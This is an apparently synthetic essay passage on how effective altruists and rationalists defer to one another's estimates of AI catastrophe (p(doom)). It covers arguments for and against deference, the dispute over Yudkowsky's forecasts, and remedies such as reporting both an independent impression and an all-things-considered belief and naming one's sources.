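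Effective altruists and rationalists could make a smaller error than the Bonn students, because many of them have read about information cascades, and the hint in the experiment shows that a reminder can help a lot. But their error could also be larger, because the students knew exactly which numbers overlapped and by how much. Someone who hears four p(doom) estimates at a conference doesn't know whether the speakers have read the same essay, so she can't correct for the overlap even if she thinks of it. Enke and Zimmermann also warn that pointing out an overlap in one context won't necessarily help people notice it in another. A reader who has learned to check whether two newspaper articles rely on the same press agency may not think to check whether two friends who both say "20%" rely on the same source.

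## Arguments for and against deferring

Never deferring would prevent people from counting one judgement several times, but almost nobody in the two communities recommends it, because nobody has time to study every question that matters to them. Members disagree about how much to defer, whom to defer to, and whether people who have studied AI risk for themselves should still defer.

### The case for deferring

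Lewis defends the most demanding position, which he calls epistemic modesty. He argues that in virtually all cases your credence should follow the balance of opinion among your epistemic peers and superiors, the people at least as likely as you to be right about the question. Your own view should count only as much as one peer's. On this view, someone who has read widely about AI and reached a p(doom) of 2% should give that estimate the same weight as one from an equally able stranger.

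Lewis imagines two equally good judges, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After they share everything they think is relevant, Adam still puts the probability at 80% and Beatrice at 40%. Oliver, an onlooker who knows only their estimates and that they are equally reliable, should say 60%, because over thousands of such disagreements he would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by siding with either. Lewis thinks Adam should do the same, because Adam is as likely as Beatrice to be missing something, and the fact that one of the estimates is his own is not evidence about the tree.

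Adam might accept 60% as the outsider's answer and then move it towards his own reading of the leaves. Lewis replies that this double counts Adam's reading, which already makes up half of the 60%. If Adam averaged the 60% with his own estimate, he would reach 70%, and his estimate would have three quarters of the weight.

Lewis thinks that Adam and Beatrice should also average their figures if they can exchange nothing else. As the example of the doctors checking a dose showed, that is right only when both have seen much the same evidence. Otherwise Adam should combine her evidence with his instead of averaging, though he would still have no reason to favour his own figure.

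Lewis also compares people to cheap thermometers. If the errors are independent, averaging ten readings makes the error about three times smaller than that of one reading, and averaging a hundred makes it ten times smaller. But if the errors of ten people have a correlation of 0.6, the error of their average is only 1.25 times smaller than one person's. This argument for trusting a crowd is therefore weaker when people in the crowd have been deferring to each other.

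Lewis recommends deferring almost completely to people who know much more. His rule of thumb is to find the plausible class of experts, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. He describes a student who learns in an introductory economics course that a minimum wage must put low-paid workers out of work. A poll of 38 economists found them about evenly divided on whether it would. They all know the introductory argument, so they presumably also know something the student doesn't. Someone who finds a one-paragraph refutation of AI risk, or a one-paragraph proof of doom, is probably missing something that experts know too.

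Stefan Schubert, commenting on Joey's post about deference culture, thought that many effective altruists still defer too little. He thought people naturally give their own beliefs far too much weight, and that effective altruists have only partly corrected this. He had also noticed newcomers criticising long-standing practices without asking whether others had already considered their objections. When asked for examples, he cited people who pursue projects he considered less effective, and granted that readers would agree only if they shared his view of what was effective.

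Most complaints about deference and p(doom) depend on the critic's own view of AI risk. Someone who thinks the community's typical estimate is far too high will probably conclude that its members defer too much, while someone who thinks it is about right will conclude that the dissenters defer too little. To settle how much people should defer, we need arguments that don't assume how dangerous AI is.

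### Finding someone to defer to

Deferring to experts requires identifying them. The philosopher Neil Levy, who has defended deference against the charge that it is uncritical, accepts that this is hard. In *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism* (Levy, 2025), he writes that novices can't responsibly assess the evidence on vaccines, so they have to choose which experts to trust without being able to judge the subject. He thinks people do this better than their critics suppose, by looking for signs of competence and for motives to mislead. He adds that when we believe we have caught an expert in a mistake, we should usually assume that the mistake is ours.

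The usual signs of expertise are less helpful for p(doom) than for vaccines. Vaccines have a long record of outcomes, whereas nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes correctly. Building AI systems takes different skills from forecasting their effects on the world. Time spent thinking about AI risk is a weaker sign than it may seem, because people who already believe the risk is high are more likely to spend years on it, as Emrik's comparison with philosophers of religion suggested.

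Joey made a similar point about organisations in his reply to Schubert. He argued that a research institute hires people whose views already fit its own, so the hours its staff have spent on a question are a poor guide to how open the question was when they began. Some views also go unheard. Joey, for example, took much less part in effective altruist discussions while he thought direct charity work did the most good.

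Lewis answers objections of this kind by asking "How are you better?" A forum reader who distrusts AI safety researchers because of how they came to the field was probably drawn to the subject for similar reasons, and she knows less about it. Even if she could show that she was more reliable than they are, another group might be more reliable still. Their bias therefore gives her a reason to look for other experts rather than rely on her own impression.

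But then her p(doom) depends on which groups she chooses and how she combines their estimates. Suppose one group says 1% and another says 40%. The average is 20.5%, nearly all of which comes from the more worried group. If she instead averages the logarithms of their odds, as many forecasters prefer, she gets 7.6%. Under Lewis's rule, she should have little confidence in either answer, which is sensible, but she still has to decide what to do.

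In *Ingroup deference*, the economist Philip Trammell offered a way to decide when a community's unusual beliefs deserve extra weight. He starts from Robert Aumann's theorem that two people cannot knowingly go on disagreeing if they have the same prior probabilities, both update correctly, and both know this about each other (and know that they know it, and so on). When a community keeps disagreeing with outsiders, the explanation may be either that its members started with unusual priors or that they have learned more than outsiders realise.

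Trammell suggests finding out whether a community's members reached their views by studying the subject or joined because they already held them. Suppose members have a typical p(doom) of 20% and outsiders 2%. If most members started near 2% and rose as they studied, their estimate reflects what they learned, and it makes sense to move towards it. If most joined because they were already near 20%, the estimate reflects who joins, and it makes sense to move towards the outsiders' estimate. Someone who has followed the community for years can tell these cases apart better than an outsider can.

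One commenter objected that effective altruists have always been more open to possibilities that sound like science fiction, and that many of these have recently come true, so their unusual starting beliefs might deserve trust. Trammell replied that outsiders can see that record too, so anyone who gives it more weight than outsiders do needs a reason to think she judges it better. He accepted that his rule is hard to apply. Few people accurately remember what they believed before they joined the community, and someone who has absorbed its views may sincerely remember having been persuaded.

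A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a summary of Lewis's essay, asked what a modest person should do if the experts on knowledge reject strong modesty. Her own rule implies that she should give it up. Lewis could exempt the rule from itself, but he would have to explain why other rules don't deserve the same exemption. The puzzle matters less to someone who defers only on particular questions, such as p(doom).

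### What deferring costs

Even if deferring makes each person's estimate more accurate, it can leave the group worse informed. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly of MIRI, listed ways this happens in *Dangers of deference* (Benson-Tilsen, 2022). One is that borrowed opinions lack the detail that produced them, so they are hard to act on or update. A researcher may say 20% because she expects AI systems to hide their aims, or because she expects companies to race each other and cut corners. Someone who borrows only the number can't tell whether to work on detecting deception or on regulating the companies.

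Another argument against deferring is that people stop looking for evidence. People who will adopt a researcher's estimate regardless of their own findings have little reason to investigate, and Benson-Tilsen thinks they sense this and lose interest. The group then has fewer people who might notice that the researcher is wrong.

He also expected deference to reinforce itself. People often choose whom to defer to by seeing whom others defer to, so a respected person gains followers without giving anyone new reasons. Funders who rely on borrowed opinions create openings for hype and fraud. Followers may also adopt beliefs that their leader never held, because they infer his beliefs from his behaviour. For example, if a well-known researcher leaves technical work to campaign for regulation, some of his admirers may conclude that his p(doom) has risen, when he may have found that he was better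 at campaigning.

One commenter was unconvinced and thought that "delegating" beliefs, the term they preferred, brought massive gains in efficiency, and probably in accuracy, as long as people delegated to mainstream thinkers and not to contrarians. Benson-Tilsen had also said that deferring often makes sense. But the commenter's condition is awkward for p(doom), because it could steer people away from deferring to Yudkowsky and perhaps to most of the AI safety community.

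Emrik suggested, under Joey's post, that the right amount of deference depends on what a person is trying to contribute:

| Role | What the person contributes | How far to defer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker, such as a donor | Good use of money or authority | Whenever someone else probably knows better |
| Explorer, such as a researcher on an unsolved problem | Insights that others have missed | Little; sharing everyone's beliefs means searching where they have already looked |
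| Forecaster | Accurate estimates that others can safely rely on | Carefully, since errors spread to those who rely on the forecast |

He noted that nobody fits only one role, and that people should notice which one they are in. The roles explain much of the disagreement between Lewis and Benson-Tilsen. Lewis wants individuals to hold accurate beliefs, so he is mostly advising decision-makers, whereas Benson-Tilsen worries about the supply of explorers. Barnett's logic team showed a similar conflict, since a player could make her own answer more accurate by copying Violet while making the team's answer worse. Levy, too, thinks that groups do best when their members defer on most things but dissent in the narrow area where they are expert.

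Deferred estimates are harder to distinguish from independent ones in conversation. If a donor averages several researchers' estimates and tells a friend the result, the friend may mistake it for the donor's own forecast.

### Experience and openness about deferring

Joey thought that people should defer less as they learn more. He compared John, who has read one book on effective altruism and gives to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, with Sally, who has spent several hundred hours on effective altruist material and works full-time in the movement. In Joey's view, John is right to defer. Sally knows of some unusual opportunities that most effective altruists aren't aware of, but she assumes that professional grantmakers have better judgement and divides her money among their funds, which Joey considered a real loss.

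Lewis would say that studying a subject for months doesn't make someone a peer of those who have studied it for years, and that even a leading expert should give her own view only one expert's share of the weight. Joey accepted equal weighting among peers in his reply to Schubert, so he and Lewis disagree less than they first appear to. Joey's case for Sally's independence depends more on the benefit to the movement. If a few funders make all the judgements, a project they overlook will get no money, even if their judgement is better than Sally's on average.

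In June 2022, he gave two examples of valuable organisations that experienced people had advised against, the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed that November, and a court later convicted its founder, who had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, of fraud. The outcome shows how hard it is to judge from a project's early success whether ignoring experienced people was wise, though it doesn't show that deferring is right in general.

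Joey's distinction between facts and values is more useful for p(doom). He thought it reasonable to defer to GiveWell on how many lives a malaria charity saves, but less reasonable to defer to it on how to weigh extra income against lives saved. A p(doom) can combine both kinds of judgement. It can depend on whether people will permanently lose control of AI, a factual question on which someone else may know better. It can also depend on whether a comfortable life without that control counts as doom, which is partly a question of value. Anyone who copies a p(doom) also copies its author's answer to that question.

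Kokotajlo doubted that effective altruists defer more than other groups do. In other groups he had belonged to, such as graduate students, people would say "I think X" without explaining why. Effective altruists might defer about as often but be much more likely to admit it. If so, their deference does less harm, because listeners can discount an estimate they know came from someone else.

This seems to conflict with Gaensbauer's experience that people generally didn't say whom they were deferring to, though neither man had measured anything. Another commenter replied that effective altruists still defer a lot by the standards they claim to follow. Kokotajlo agreed. He wanted most of them to defer less and was especially frustrated by their deference on AI timelines. A third commenter warned that admitting deference might convince outsiders that the community reasons more carefully than others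 without making its conclusions more reliable.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's estimates

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong essay usually known as "Death with Dignity". He presented the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone as close to 100% and suggested that people could at best hope to die with dignity. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought some readers were now more frightened than the arguments justified, and he responded that June in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022).

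Garfinkel argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky on the size of the risk any more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. He said that Yudkowsky's arguments deserved attention and that Yudkowsky hadn't asked anyone to defer to him. Garfinkel put existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he still considered extremely high. He worried that exaggerated estimates would distort priorities, harm people's mental health and make the community look like a cult.

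He used what he called cherry-picked examples from Yudkowsky's forecasting record:

- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, with extinction as the default result.
- In 2001 he seems to have thought that his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he expected a small group with little computing power to create an AI that would rapidly improve itself. Progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data.
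- By the early 2010s he put doom at around 50%, using arguments that Garfinkel thought had important gaps.

The first two forecasts have clearly failed. The others are harder to judge, and Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky was more reasonable than Hanson on some points in the 2008 debate. Hanson had also praised Cyc, an AI project that Garfinkel now considered a dead end. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky tended to express dramatic views with too much confidence, and that his extreme p(doom) was another example of this.

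After a long discussion, Garfinkel wrote down what he would change. Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone, and had developed many of the original arguments. Garfinkel had claimed that Yudkowsky's poor forecasts at least cancelled out these advantages, but had done little to show it, and he accepted that readers could fairly call his central thesis under-supported. He also admitted choosing the examples that came to mind first, after an earlier reading of old documents had left him with a bad impression. He might have to remove an example about a mathematical argument for AI risk, because commenters had pointed out a more generous reading of it.

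He stood by his claims that influential people's records should be open to public discussion and that Yudkowsky's showed a bias towards drama. He also argued that the pioneers of an idea aren't always its best judges. The first person to take seriously the theory that covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best person to ask whether it did. Pioneers may be attached to their ideas, and some may be early because they were convinced before the evidence justified it.

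Garfinkel also argued that deference to Yudkowsky influences many people's estimates, citing mainly the reaction to "Death with Dignity". The essay contained few new arguments, and he couldn't imagine a similar one by someone else having nearly as much impact. If so, readers were responding to the fact that Yudkowsky held the views in the essay.

This is suggestive, but nobody measured whether readers' p(doom) rose, and an essay can frighten people without changing their estimates. The essay may have made the conclusion vivid for the first time to readers who had accepted Yudkowsky's arguments years earlier. Some of the reaction may also have been to the news that MIRI's founder seemed to have lost hope. Deferring wouldn't have been a mistake in itself, since a change of mind by someone who has spent two decades on a subject is evidence. But readers would have been double counting if they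 treated his despair as separate evidence from arguments they had already counted, or counted it again each time a friend repeated it.

### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, voted against Garfinkel's post and explained why in the comments. He agreed that some people give Yudkowsky's views too much weight and that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he called it transparently false that Yudkowsky deserved no more deference than other researchers. He argued that Yudkowsky had proved to be one of the best thinkers on a very difficult subject, that anyone who breaks new ground will have "a mixed track record", and that most researchers with cleaner records had never made big claims. Ngo thought deferring mainly helps people decide which ideas to take seriously, and that originality matters more for this than calibration (having things you call 90% likely happen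 about 90% of the time).

Garfinkel answered that Yudkowsky could be an unusually innovative thinker without his probabilities deserving unusual weight. By 2022 the community already accepted that AI risk was worth taking seriously, and it needed to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%.

Ngo also cited effective altruists' strong shift towards Yudkowsky's views over a decade, and found this more compelling than Garfinkel's examples. Garfinkel wasn't persuaded. The shift is weaker evidence than it looks, because it supports trusting Yudkowsky's judgment only to the extent that people assessed his ideas for themselves rather than deferring to him.

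Ngo's objection that matters most for p(doom) was that judging people by their track records favours those who report all-things-considered beliefs. Suppose nine researchers publish their independent impressions on many questions, and Quentin publishes the average of their figures. Quentin's record will be better than most of theirs, though he has contributed no evidence. Newcomers who look for the best record will defer to him. If the researchers notice his success and start copying him, his average will increasingly consist of his own earlier figures. Ngo feared that people would end up "deferring to people who are deferring to people", and that those with original ideas would lose their influence because critics had collected their worst mistakes.

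Someone could avoid the problem by comparing independent impressions only with other independent impressions, but few people say whether that is what they are reporting. This also wouldn't excuse every failed forecast on Garfinkel's list, because an independent impression can be overconfident. Expecting human extinction from nanotechnology by 2010 seems to be an example. People still disagreed about whether to give an original but overconfident thinker less weight, or to correct his figures for overconfidence and then give them a lot of weight.

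Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that Ngo was thinking only of researchers. Donors have to make decisions now, and the figures make a great difference to them. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, work to prevent extinction by engineered viruses matters in only one world in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, such work keeps more than half its value. (Shah said later that he had only heard the 99.99% second-hand, so even a dispute about deferring to Yudkowsky relied on a figure that Yudkowsky may never have given.)

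Ngo replied that people should defer to whole worldviews, not to single answers. For example, Yudkowsky thinks that AI is overwhelmingly important but that most attempts to make it safe are hopeless. A donor who adopts the first belief without the second will give far more to AI safety than Yudkowsky's own views would justify.

Ngo had not always been hostile to modesty. In November 2017 he published *Epistemic modesty* (Ngo, 2017) on his blog and remarked that Lewis had made very similar points a few days earlier. In June 2022 he ended a comment with "Modesty epistemology delenda est", after the Roman senator Cato's demand that Carthage be destroyed. That July he set out an alternative in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Ngo, 2022).

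In an example from Ngo, you would easily get into a famous university but regret going if one worldview is right, and you would have almost no chance of getting in but love it there if another is right. If you average the chance of admission and the value of attending separately, you get a fair chance of a fairly good outcome, so you apply. Yet neither worldview justifies putting much effort into applying. Ngo therefore proposed working out what each worldview implies you should do and combining the advice, as if each worldview had votes in a parliament in proportion to how useful its advice seemed. He thought this would also discourage cycles in which everyone defers to everyone else, because people would develop and discuss their own worldviews instead of calculating all-things-considered beliefs.

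A commenter on *Ingroup deference* made a similar argument, with a numerical example of the mistake. You think a plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, and experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100. If you trust yourself and the experts equally, averaging the chances gives 50% and averaging the rewards gives $550, so the plan seems to be worth $275. But the plan is worth $900 by your estimates and $10 by the experts', and the average of those is $455.

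Trammell answered with the example of a corner sticking out of the ground, which might belong to a treasure chest or a boulder. The chance of digging it up and the value of doing so both depend on which it is, and ordinary probabilities can handle this. The same is true of the plan. Its all-things-considered chance of success is 50%, but successes come mostly from the cases in which you were right about the plan, so the expected reward given success is $910 rather than $550. The plan's expected value is half of $910, or $455. The error came from averaging the chance of success and the reward separately when the two are linked. Someone can therefore hold an all-things-considered p(doom), as long as she doesn't multiply it by a separately averaged estimate of how much her work would help.

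Other readers doubted the parliament for different reasons. A commenter under the LessWrong version of *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* thought that most worldviews make strong claims about only a few things, so people could examine the parts of each worldview and combine them instead of treating each one as a single unit. Ngo conceded that past advice is harder to judge than past predictions.

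The parliament would not prevent double counting either. If the newcomer's eight acquaintances each had a seat, the essay they had all read would determine eight of the ten votes. Ngo gives votes to worldviews, not to people, but this helps only if the newcomer knows that the eight share one. Donors would also still have to settle Garfinkel's question about how much weight Yudkowsky deserves, because, as Shah pointed out, cutting someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 would redirect a fifth of the resources.

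### Benson-Tilsen and Wei Dai

Benson-Tilsen returned to the subject in November 2025 with *The problem of graceful deference* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025). He assumed that everyone has to defer on most questions and asked how to do it with less damage. Around 2016, when people asked why he worked on decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, he would give a long technical justification. He now wished he had begun by saying that he worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did, because it seemed interesting, and because he knew mathematics.

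He called Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AGI, but thought that deferring to him had led people to make the same mistake together, putting too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading society not to build AGI. He thought they could have avoided this by remaining open to other approaches, or just by saying that they were deferring. He also thought the consensus that AGI would arrive within a decade was less solid than it looked. If people named the person whose forecast they had adopted, he could criticise that person's reasoning instead of "an amorphous unaccountable ooze".

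Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, disputed the praise, saying that Yudkowsky had made serious strategic mistakes, such as believing that a small team could win a race to build safe AI, concentrating on one kind of AI risk, and writing so confidently that readers deferred too much. Dai had argued against some of these positions at the time. He thought anyone planning a career in AI safety could have studied the main strategic questions first instead of deferring on them.

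Benson-Tilsen answered that each of those questions could take up a whole career, and that he couldn't have mastered them as a young newcomer. Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky had also been young when he did much of his thinking, and had less to build on. He suggested that Yudkowsky was better at explaining the strategic background than at choosing a strategy, and that people had wrongly deferred to him on strategy because he was good at explaining the background. Garfinkel had made a similar distinction between having original ideas and giving reliable probabilities.

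Much of the exchange was then about a misunderstanding. Dai took the praise of Yudkowsky as a defence of deferring to him, but Benson-Tilsen had meant that deferring went badly even with the best available person. Dai accepted that he had partly misread the post, but noted that it said people "don't have to stop deferring" to avoid the failure. He thought this made the example confusing if many of them could and should have judged for themselves. Benson-Tilsen banned Dai from commenting on his posts for "grossly negligent reading comprehension", but later added that he no longer thought the description fair.

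Another reader defended Dai by citing the votes on his first comment, which seemed to show that people had found it valuable. Dai warned against relying on the votes because an early strong vote had moved the comment to a prominent place on the site's front page, where people who hadn't followed the discussion may have added more.

Dai still wanted to know why so many capable people had deferred to Yudkowsky and missed his mistakes, and wondered whether his reputation or confident style had overly impressed them. Benson-Tilsen considered the question off-topic but said that youth was obviously part of it, along with the ordinary human wish to conform to one's group. He had been paid by the institute that Yudkowsky founded, and said he had felt a stronger obligation not to defer because of it.

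## Remedies: reporting two numbers and naming the source

Most of the remedies effective altruists and rationalists have proposed let people defer as much as they like, provided that others can tell. This sidesteps the dispute between Lewis and his critics, because a listener who knows which estimates are borrowed can count them properly whether or not borrowing them was wise.

### Stating both numbers

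The main proposal comes from Aird, who tries to keep his independent impression separate from his all-things-considered belief and to say which one he is giving. He also tries to feel comfortable stating an impression that differs from those of people who know more than he does. He tries always to base his decisions on his all-things-considered belief.

Suppose Leila studies the arguments about AI and reaches a p(doom) of 5%. Four people whose judgement she trusts as much as her own tell her their independent impressions of 10%, 20%, 20% and 30%. She averages all five and gets 17%.

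If a pollster asks for her p(doom), she should say 5%, because the poll may well include the other four, and answering 17% would then count their views twice. If she is deciding whether to leave her job to work on AI safety, she should use 17%. She should also give 17% to a friend who wants to know what to believe and won't ask anyone else, but 5% to a friend who plans to ask ten people.

If all five people reported their all-things-considered beliefs to the poll, its average would still be 17%. But readers would see five people in exact agreement and would not learn that those people's own estimates ranged from 5% to 30%. They would probably think the question is much closer to settled than it is.

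Leila often won't know what the other person will use her answer for, which is a reason to give both numbers. Aird thought which number is best to report depends on the context, and mainly wanted people to be willing to give either and to say which one they were giving.

A commenter called xccf accepted the advice about reporting but not the advice about decisions. If everyone chose their work by their independent impressions, the community's effort would roughly match the spread of its members' opinions, which xccf thought was a decent first approximation to what the community as a whole should believe. If everyone acted on nearly the same all-things-considered belief, too many people might prepare for the most likely scenario. For example, if 60 of 100 people think on their own reading that AI is the greatest danger and 40 think engineered viruses are, all 100 may conclude after hearing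 each other's views that AI is probably the greater danger, and go to work on it.

Aird replied that people's skills differ too much for this to be a good general rule. Alice may think one problem the most important but be much better suited to working on another, which Bob considers vital. If Bob is in the opposite position and they trust each other's judgement, both may think each should work on the other's favourite problem. Aird thought the 100 people could avoid crowding into AI by remembering how uncertain they are and spreading their efforts. But xccf pointed out that they would also need to know how many people were already working on each problem. Aird accepted two of xccf's other arguments, that people understand their own impressions in more detail than beliefs they have partly borrowed, and that they may find acting on their own impressions more motivating.

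Another commenter, Michael Plant, wanted more advice on when to move from the first number to the second. If you understand someone's reasons and are confident that they have overlooked something, moving towards their view risks groupthink. Deferring makes more sense when you must decide and can't find out why you disagree. For example, he wouldn't check a doctor's reasoning before taking medicine for a minor ailment. So before Leila averages in the 30%, she should ask how that person reached it. If they relied on an argument she has already examined and rejected, she has less reason to change her estimate.

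### Naming the source

Clarke's remedy is easier to follow, because people can name a source without having a view of their own. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, he suggested that a person might say they just "defer to Ajeya's timelines because she seems to have thought the most about it". He also suggested that anyone who asks for someone's timeline should ask how they arrived at it.

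The same openness would work for p(doom). Someone might say, "I go with the 20% in an essay I read last year. I think the author meant extinction this century, but I haven't checked her argument." The listener learns where the number came from, what it probably refers to and how closely the speaker has examined the argument behind it.

Benson-Tilsen endorsed this remedy most strongly. In *The problem of graceful deference*, he summed up his advice to people who defer to Yudkowsky as "We just have to say that we're deferring." Listeners can then check whether Yudkowsky really holds the view, which is useful when even Shah's 99.99% was second-hand.

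He followed this in November 2025 with *Tools for deferring gracefully*, a list of habits that he admitted to using only "a bit" himself. One is to say where you got a piece of information, so that listeners who hear it again from someone else don't count it twice. Naming the source also helps limit the spread of errors. In his example, someone who hears that a drug causes brain bleeds can do little with the claim, but if the speaker names the study, the listener may be able to reply that its analysis was wrong. Similarly, if the author of a widely copied p(doom) finds a mistake in her calculation, only people who remember getting their numbers from her will know to revise them.

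People can't name a source they don't realise they have, so Benson-Tilsen listed some signs of deferring. You may associate an idea with a particular person, or struggle to recall the evidence for it or what would change your mind. You may feel nervous about saying the opposite, or faintly superior when you explain to a newcomer what informed people think. He added that none of these signs proves you are deferring.

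In some communities, anyone who makes a claim is expected to defend it or give it up, which pushes people to invent reasons for views they took from others. Benson-Tilsen also suggested that people who fear losing an argument by admitting they deferred name the person they trust, say why, and invite the critic to debate that person.

A p(doom) estimate borrowed from a researcher can still be open to argument. The person who borrowed it may be unable to judge new evidence about AI, but she can say what would make her stop trusting the researcher, such as a visible error in an important step of his case or a history of plausible arguments that turned out wrong.

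People who have added something of their own can say which part is theirs. Instead of saying "I think AI alignment is hard", someone might say that all the experts whose writing on AI makes sense to her think so, but that she hasn't tried working on it herself. Her own contribution is a judgement about which writing makes sense, and her listener can decide how much weight to give it. Benson-Tilsen added that anyone who adjusts a probability because of other people's opinions should also share the unadjusted one, and Aird reached the same conclusion.

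Finally, some people don't need a p(doom). Benson-Tilsen recommended arguing from a weaker claim that you can judge for yourself, when that claim is enough to support your conclusion. Someone who thinks that even a 1% risk would justify independent safety tests of AI systems can argue for the tests without choosing between 5% and 50%.

Naming sources only partly solves the problem. If five people name five different researchers, a listener will count five estimates, but the researchers may have taken theirs from one another, so someone has to ask them for their sources too. If everyone in a community openly deferred to Yudkowsky, they would know they had only one estimate, but their openness would not give them another. Dai's complaint that people who worked on AI safety should have judged more for themselves therefore still applies to those who admit they are deferring.

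### Forecasters who guard their impressions

Some people therefore have to keep producing their own estimates. Emrik gave this job to forecasters, whom he also called experts. He wrote in a comment on Cotton-Barratt's post that their role is "to be safe to defer to", so they should pay attention to arguments and observations and be very reluctant to move towards anyone's opinion, even another expert's. Experts who moved towards each other's opinions would probably become more accurate, but someone who asked five of them would hear the same shared opinion five times.

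Emrik thought decision-makers did little harm by deferring, provided nobody deferred to them in turn. He accepted that explorers' impressions might be less accurate on average than the crowd's. He counted himself as an explorer and warned readers that he was "Not safe to defer to."

For p(doom), the roles are useful mainly as labels. A donor who has averaged several researchers' estimates can say that she is speaking as a donor, and her listener will know not to count her figure as separate evidence alongside theirs. But the same person often fills two roles. The head of an AI safety organisation has to decide how to spend its money, and journalists and newcomers will also copy their p(doom). Emrik's scheme implies that such a person should budget according to one number and publish another, as Aird also proposes.

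Emrik also argued that if people trust someone more each time that person agrees with them, a group can settle on one view too early or split into camps that no longer learn from each other. He suggested judging people only by their reasoning and sincerity, never by their conclusions, but admitted that he didn't fully follow this rule because he was pessimistic enough about some ideas to treat belief in them as a sign of bad reasoning. Anyone who dismisses people solely because their p(doom) is below 1% or above 90% is doing the same.

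### Fewer links in the chain

Cotton-Barratt thought long chains of deference are unavoidable, because there are too many fields for anyone to know even which experts to listen to in each. He felt better about them when a whole community defers to a single source that everyone can see, and when some people study a topic and shorten the chain.

If a single source is wrong, everyone who uses it will be wrong together, and they will be slow to find out unless some of them keep checking it. One of his examples was a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as an estimate. That would work badly for p(doom), because nobody can collect winnings after human extinction, so traders have no reason to bet on it.

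Someone who heard "20%" from a friend of a friend could shorten the chain from three steps to one by reading the original essay. This might take an afternoon, and she would learn whether the figure covers disempowerment, what it assumes and whether the author still believes it. As Benson-Tilsen noted, investigating may not be worth any one person's time, but a group can benefit a great deal if one member does it and tells the others.

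Cotton-Barratt also suggested that organisers could state an assumption as a condition of taking part, without pressing anyone to believe it. This would have helped the recruit who mistook a research group's planning assumption for a belief. He imagined a workshop on how to prepare for a nuclear war in 2025, which people could attend without expecting one. A group could likewise plan its year around a p(doom) of 20% without asking its members to believe that figure. He thought that people who receive deference should bear much of the responsibility for discouraging it where it isn't appropriate, and that those who defer to them should tell them so. A researcher who learns that thirty colleagues rely on her estimate may describe it more carefully.

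### Eight reports sorted by origin

These remedies mostly concern speakers, but a listener can help by asking where a number comes from. Suppose the newcomer from the start of this report asks eight people at a conference for the probability that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Hugo and Ivan give their sources without being asked, and she asks the other six for theirs.

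| Person | p(doom) | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Hugo | 30% | A report, whose author he trusts |
| Farah | 30% | A podcast interview with the report's author |
| Wanda | 30% | Hugo |
| Ivan | 25% | His own numbers in the report's model |
| Yusuf | 20% | 10% on his own reading, then averaged with the report's 30% |
| Marta | 5% | Her own assessment of the arguments |
| Pia | 2% | Her own study of past technologies |
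| Tom | 30% | "It's what most people here think" |

If she had asked only for numbers, she would have found that half the people said exactly 30%, with an average of 21.5% and a median of 27.5%. She might have reported that most people at the conference put the risk at 20% to 30%, with two doubters.

She now groups the answers by origin. Hugo, Farah and Wanda are all repeating the report's 30%, so she counts them as one answer. Ivan used the report's model but chose his own probabilities, so his answer is only partly independent. She averages his 25% with the report's 30% to get 27.5% for that group. For Yusuf she uses the 10% he had before he read the report. She leaves Marta's and Pia's answers unchanged. Tom can't say where his 30% came from, but everyone else who said 30% got it from the report, so she guesses that he did too.

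That leaves four sources, at 27.5%, 10%, 5% and 2%. Their average is 11.1%, about half the earlier figure, and their median is 7.5%. The doubters are now the majority. Her new summary is that one source puts the risk at nearly 30% and three put it at 10% or less.

The average depends somewhat on the two uncertain cases. It would be 14.9% if Tom had worked out his own 30%, and 14.4% if she had counted Ivan as fully separate and kept Tom grouped with the report. Both are well below the 21.5% she started with.

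The newcomer may still decide that the report deserves more weight than Marta's or Pia's private estimates, perhaps because its author spent two years on it. If she gives it as much weight as the other three sources together, she gets 16.6%. That is reasonable if she does it because of the report's quality and not because she heard its figure often. Hugo's and Farah's trust in the author is some evidence of quality if they know the author's other work, though it is much weaker evidence than two further studies of the risk would be.

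She has also traced the estimates back only as far as the people in the room could. Marta and Pia may have read the same book, and the report's author may have borrowed a key probability from someone else. Still, she learned what she did by asking each person just one extra question.

### What people do now

The best recent example of keeping different kinds of estimate separate is about AI timelines. When the AI Futures Project corrected the press in January 2026, it also published a table that lists its models' raw outputs separately from the all-things-considered forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The group uses "all-things-considered" more loosely than Aird does, to include any adjustment the forecaster thinks the model needs, whether or not it relates to other people's opinions.

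Lifland gave the size of his adjustments and the reasons for them. His median date for AI that can automate coding was about a year and a half later than the model's. The model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy, so he thought it made progress after automated coding too slow, and his median for AGI was about a year and a half earlier than the model's. A reader who trusts only the model or only Lifland's judgement can use the part she trusts.

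The post also gives both men's median forecasts for AGI over several years, often with the reasons they changed. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and a colleague had been developing, so readers can see that the two forecasts aren't fully independent. Lifland had forgotten why his own median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but thought it was at least partly because he had been "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines".

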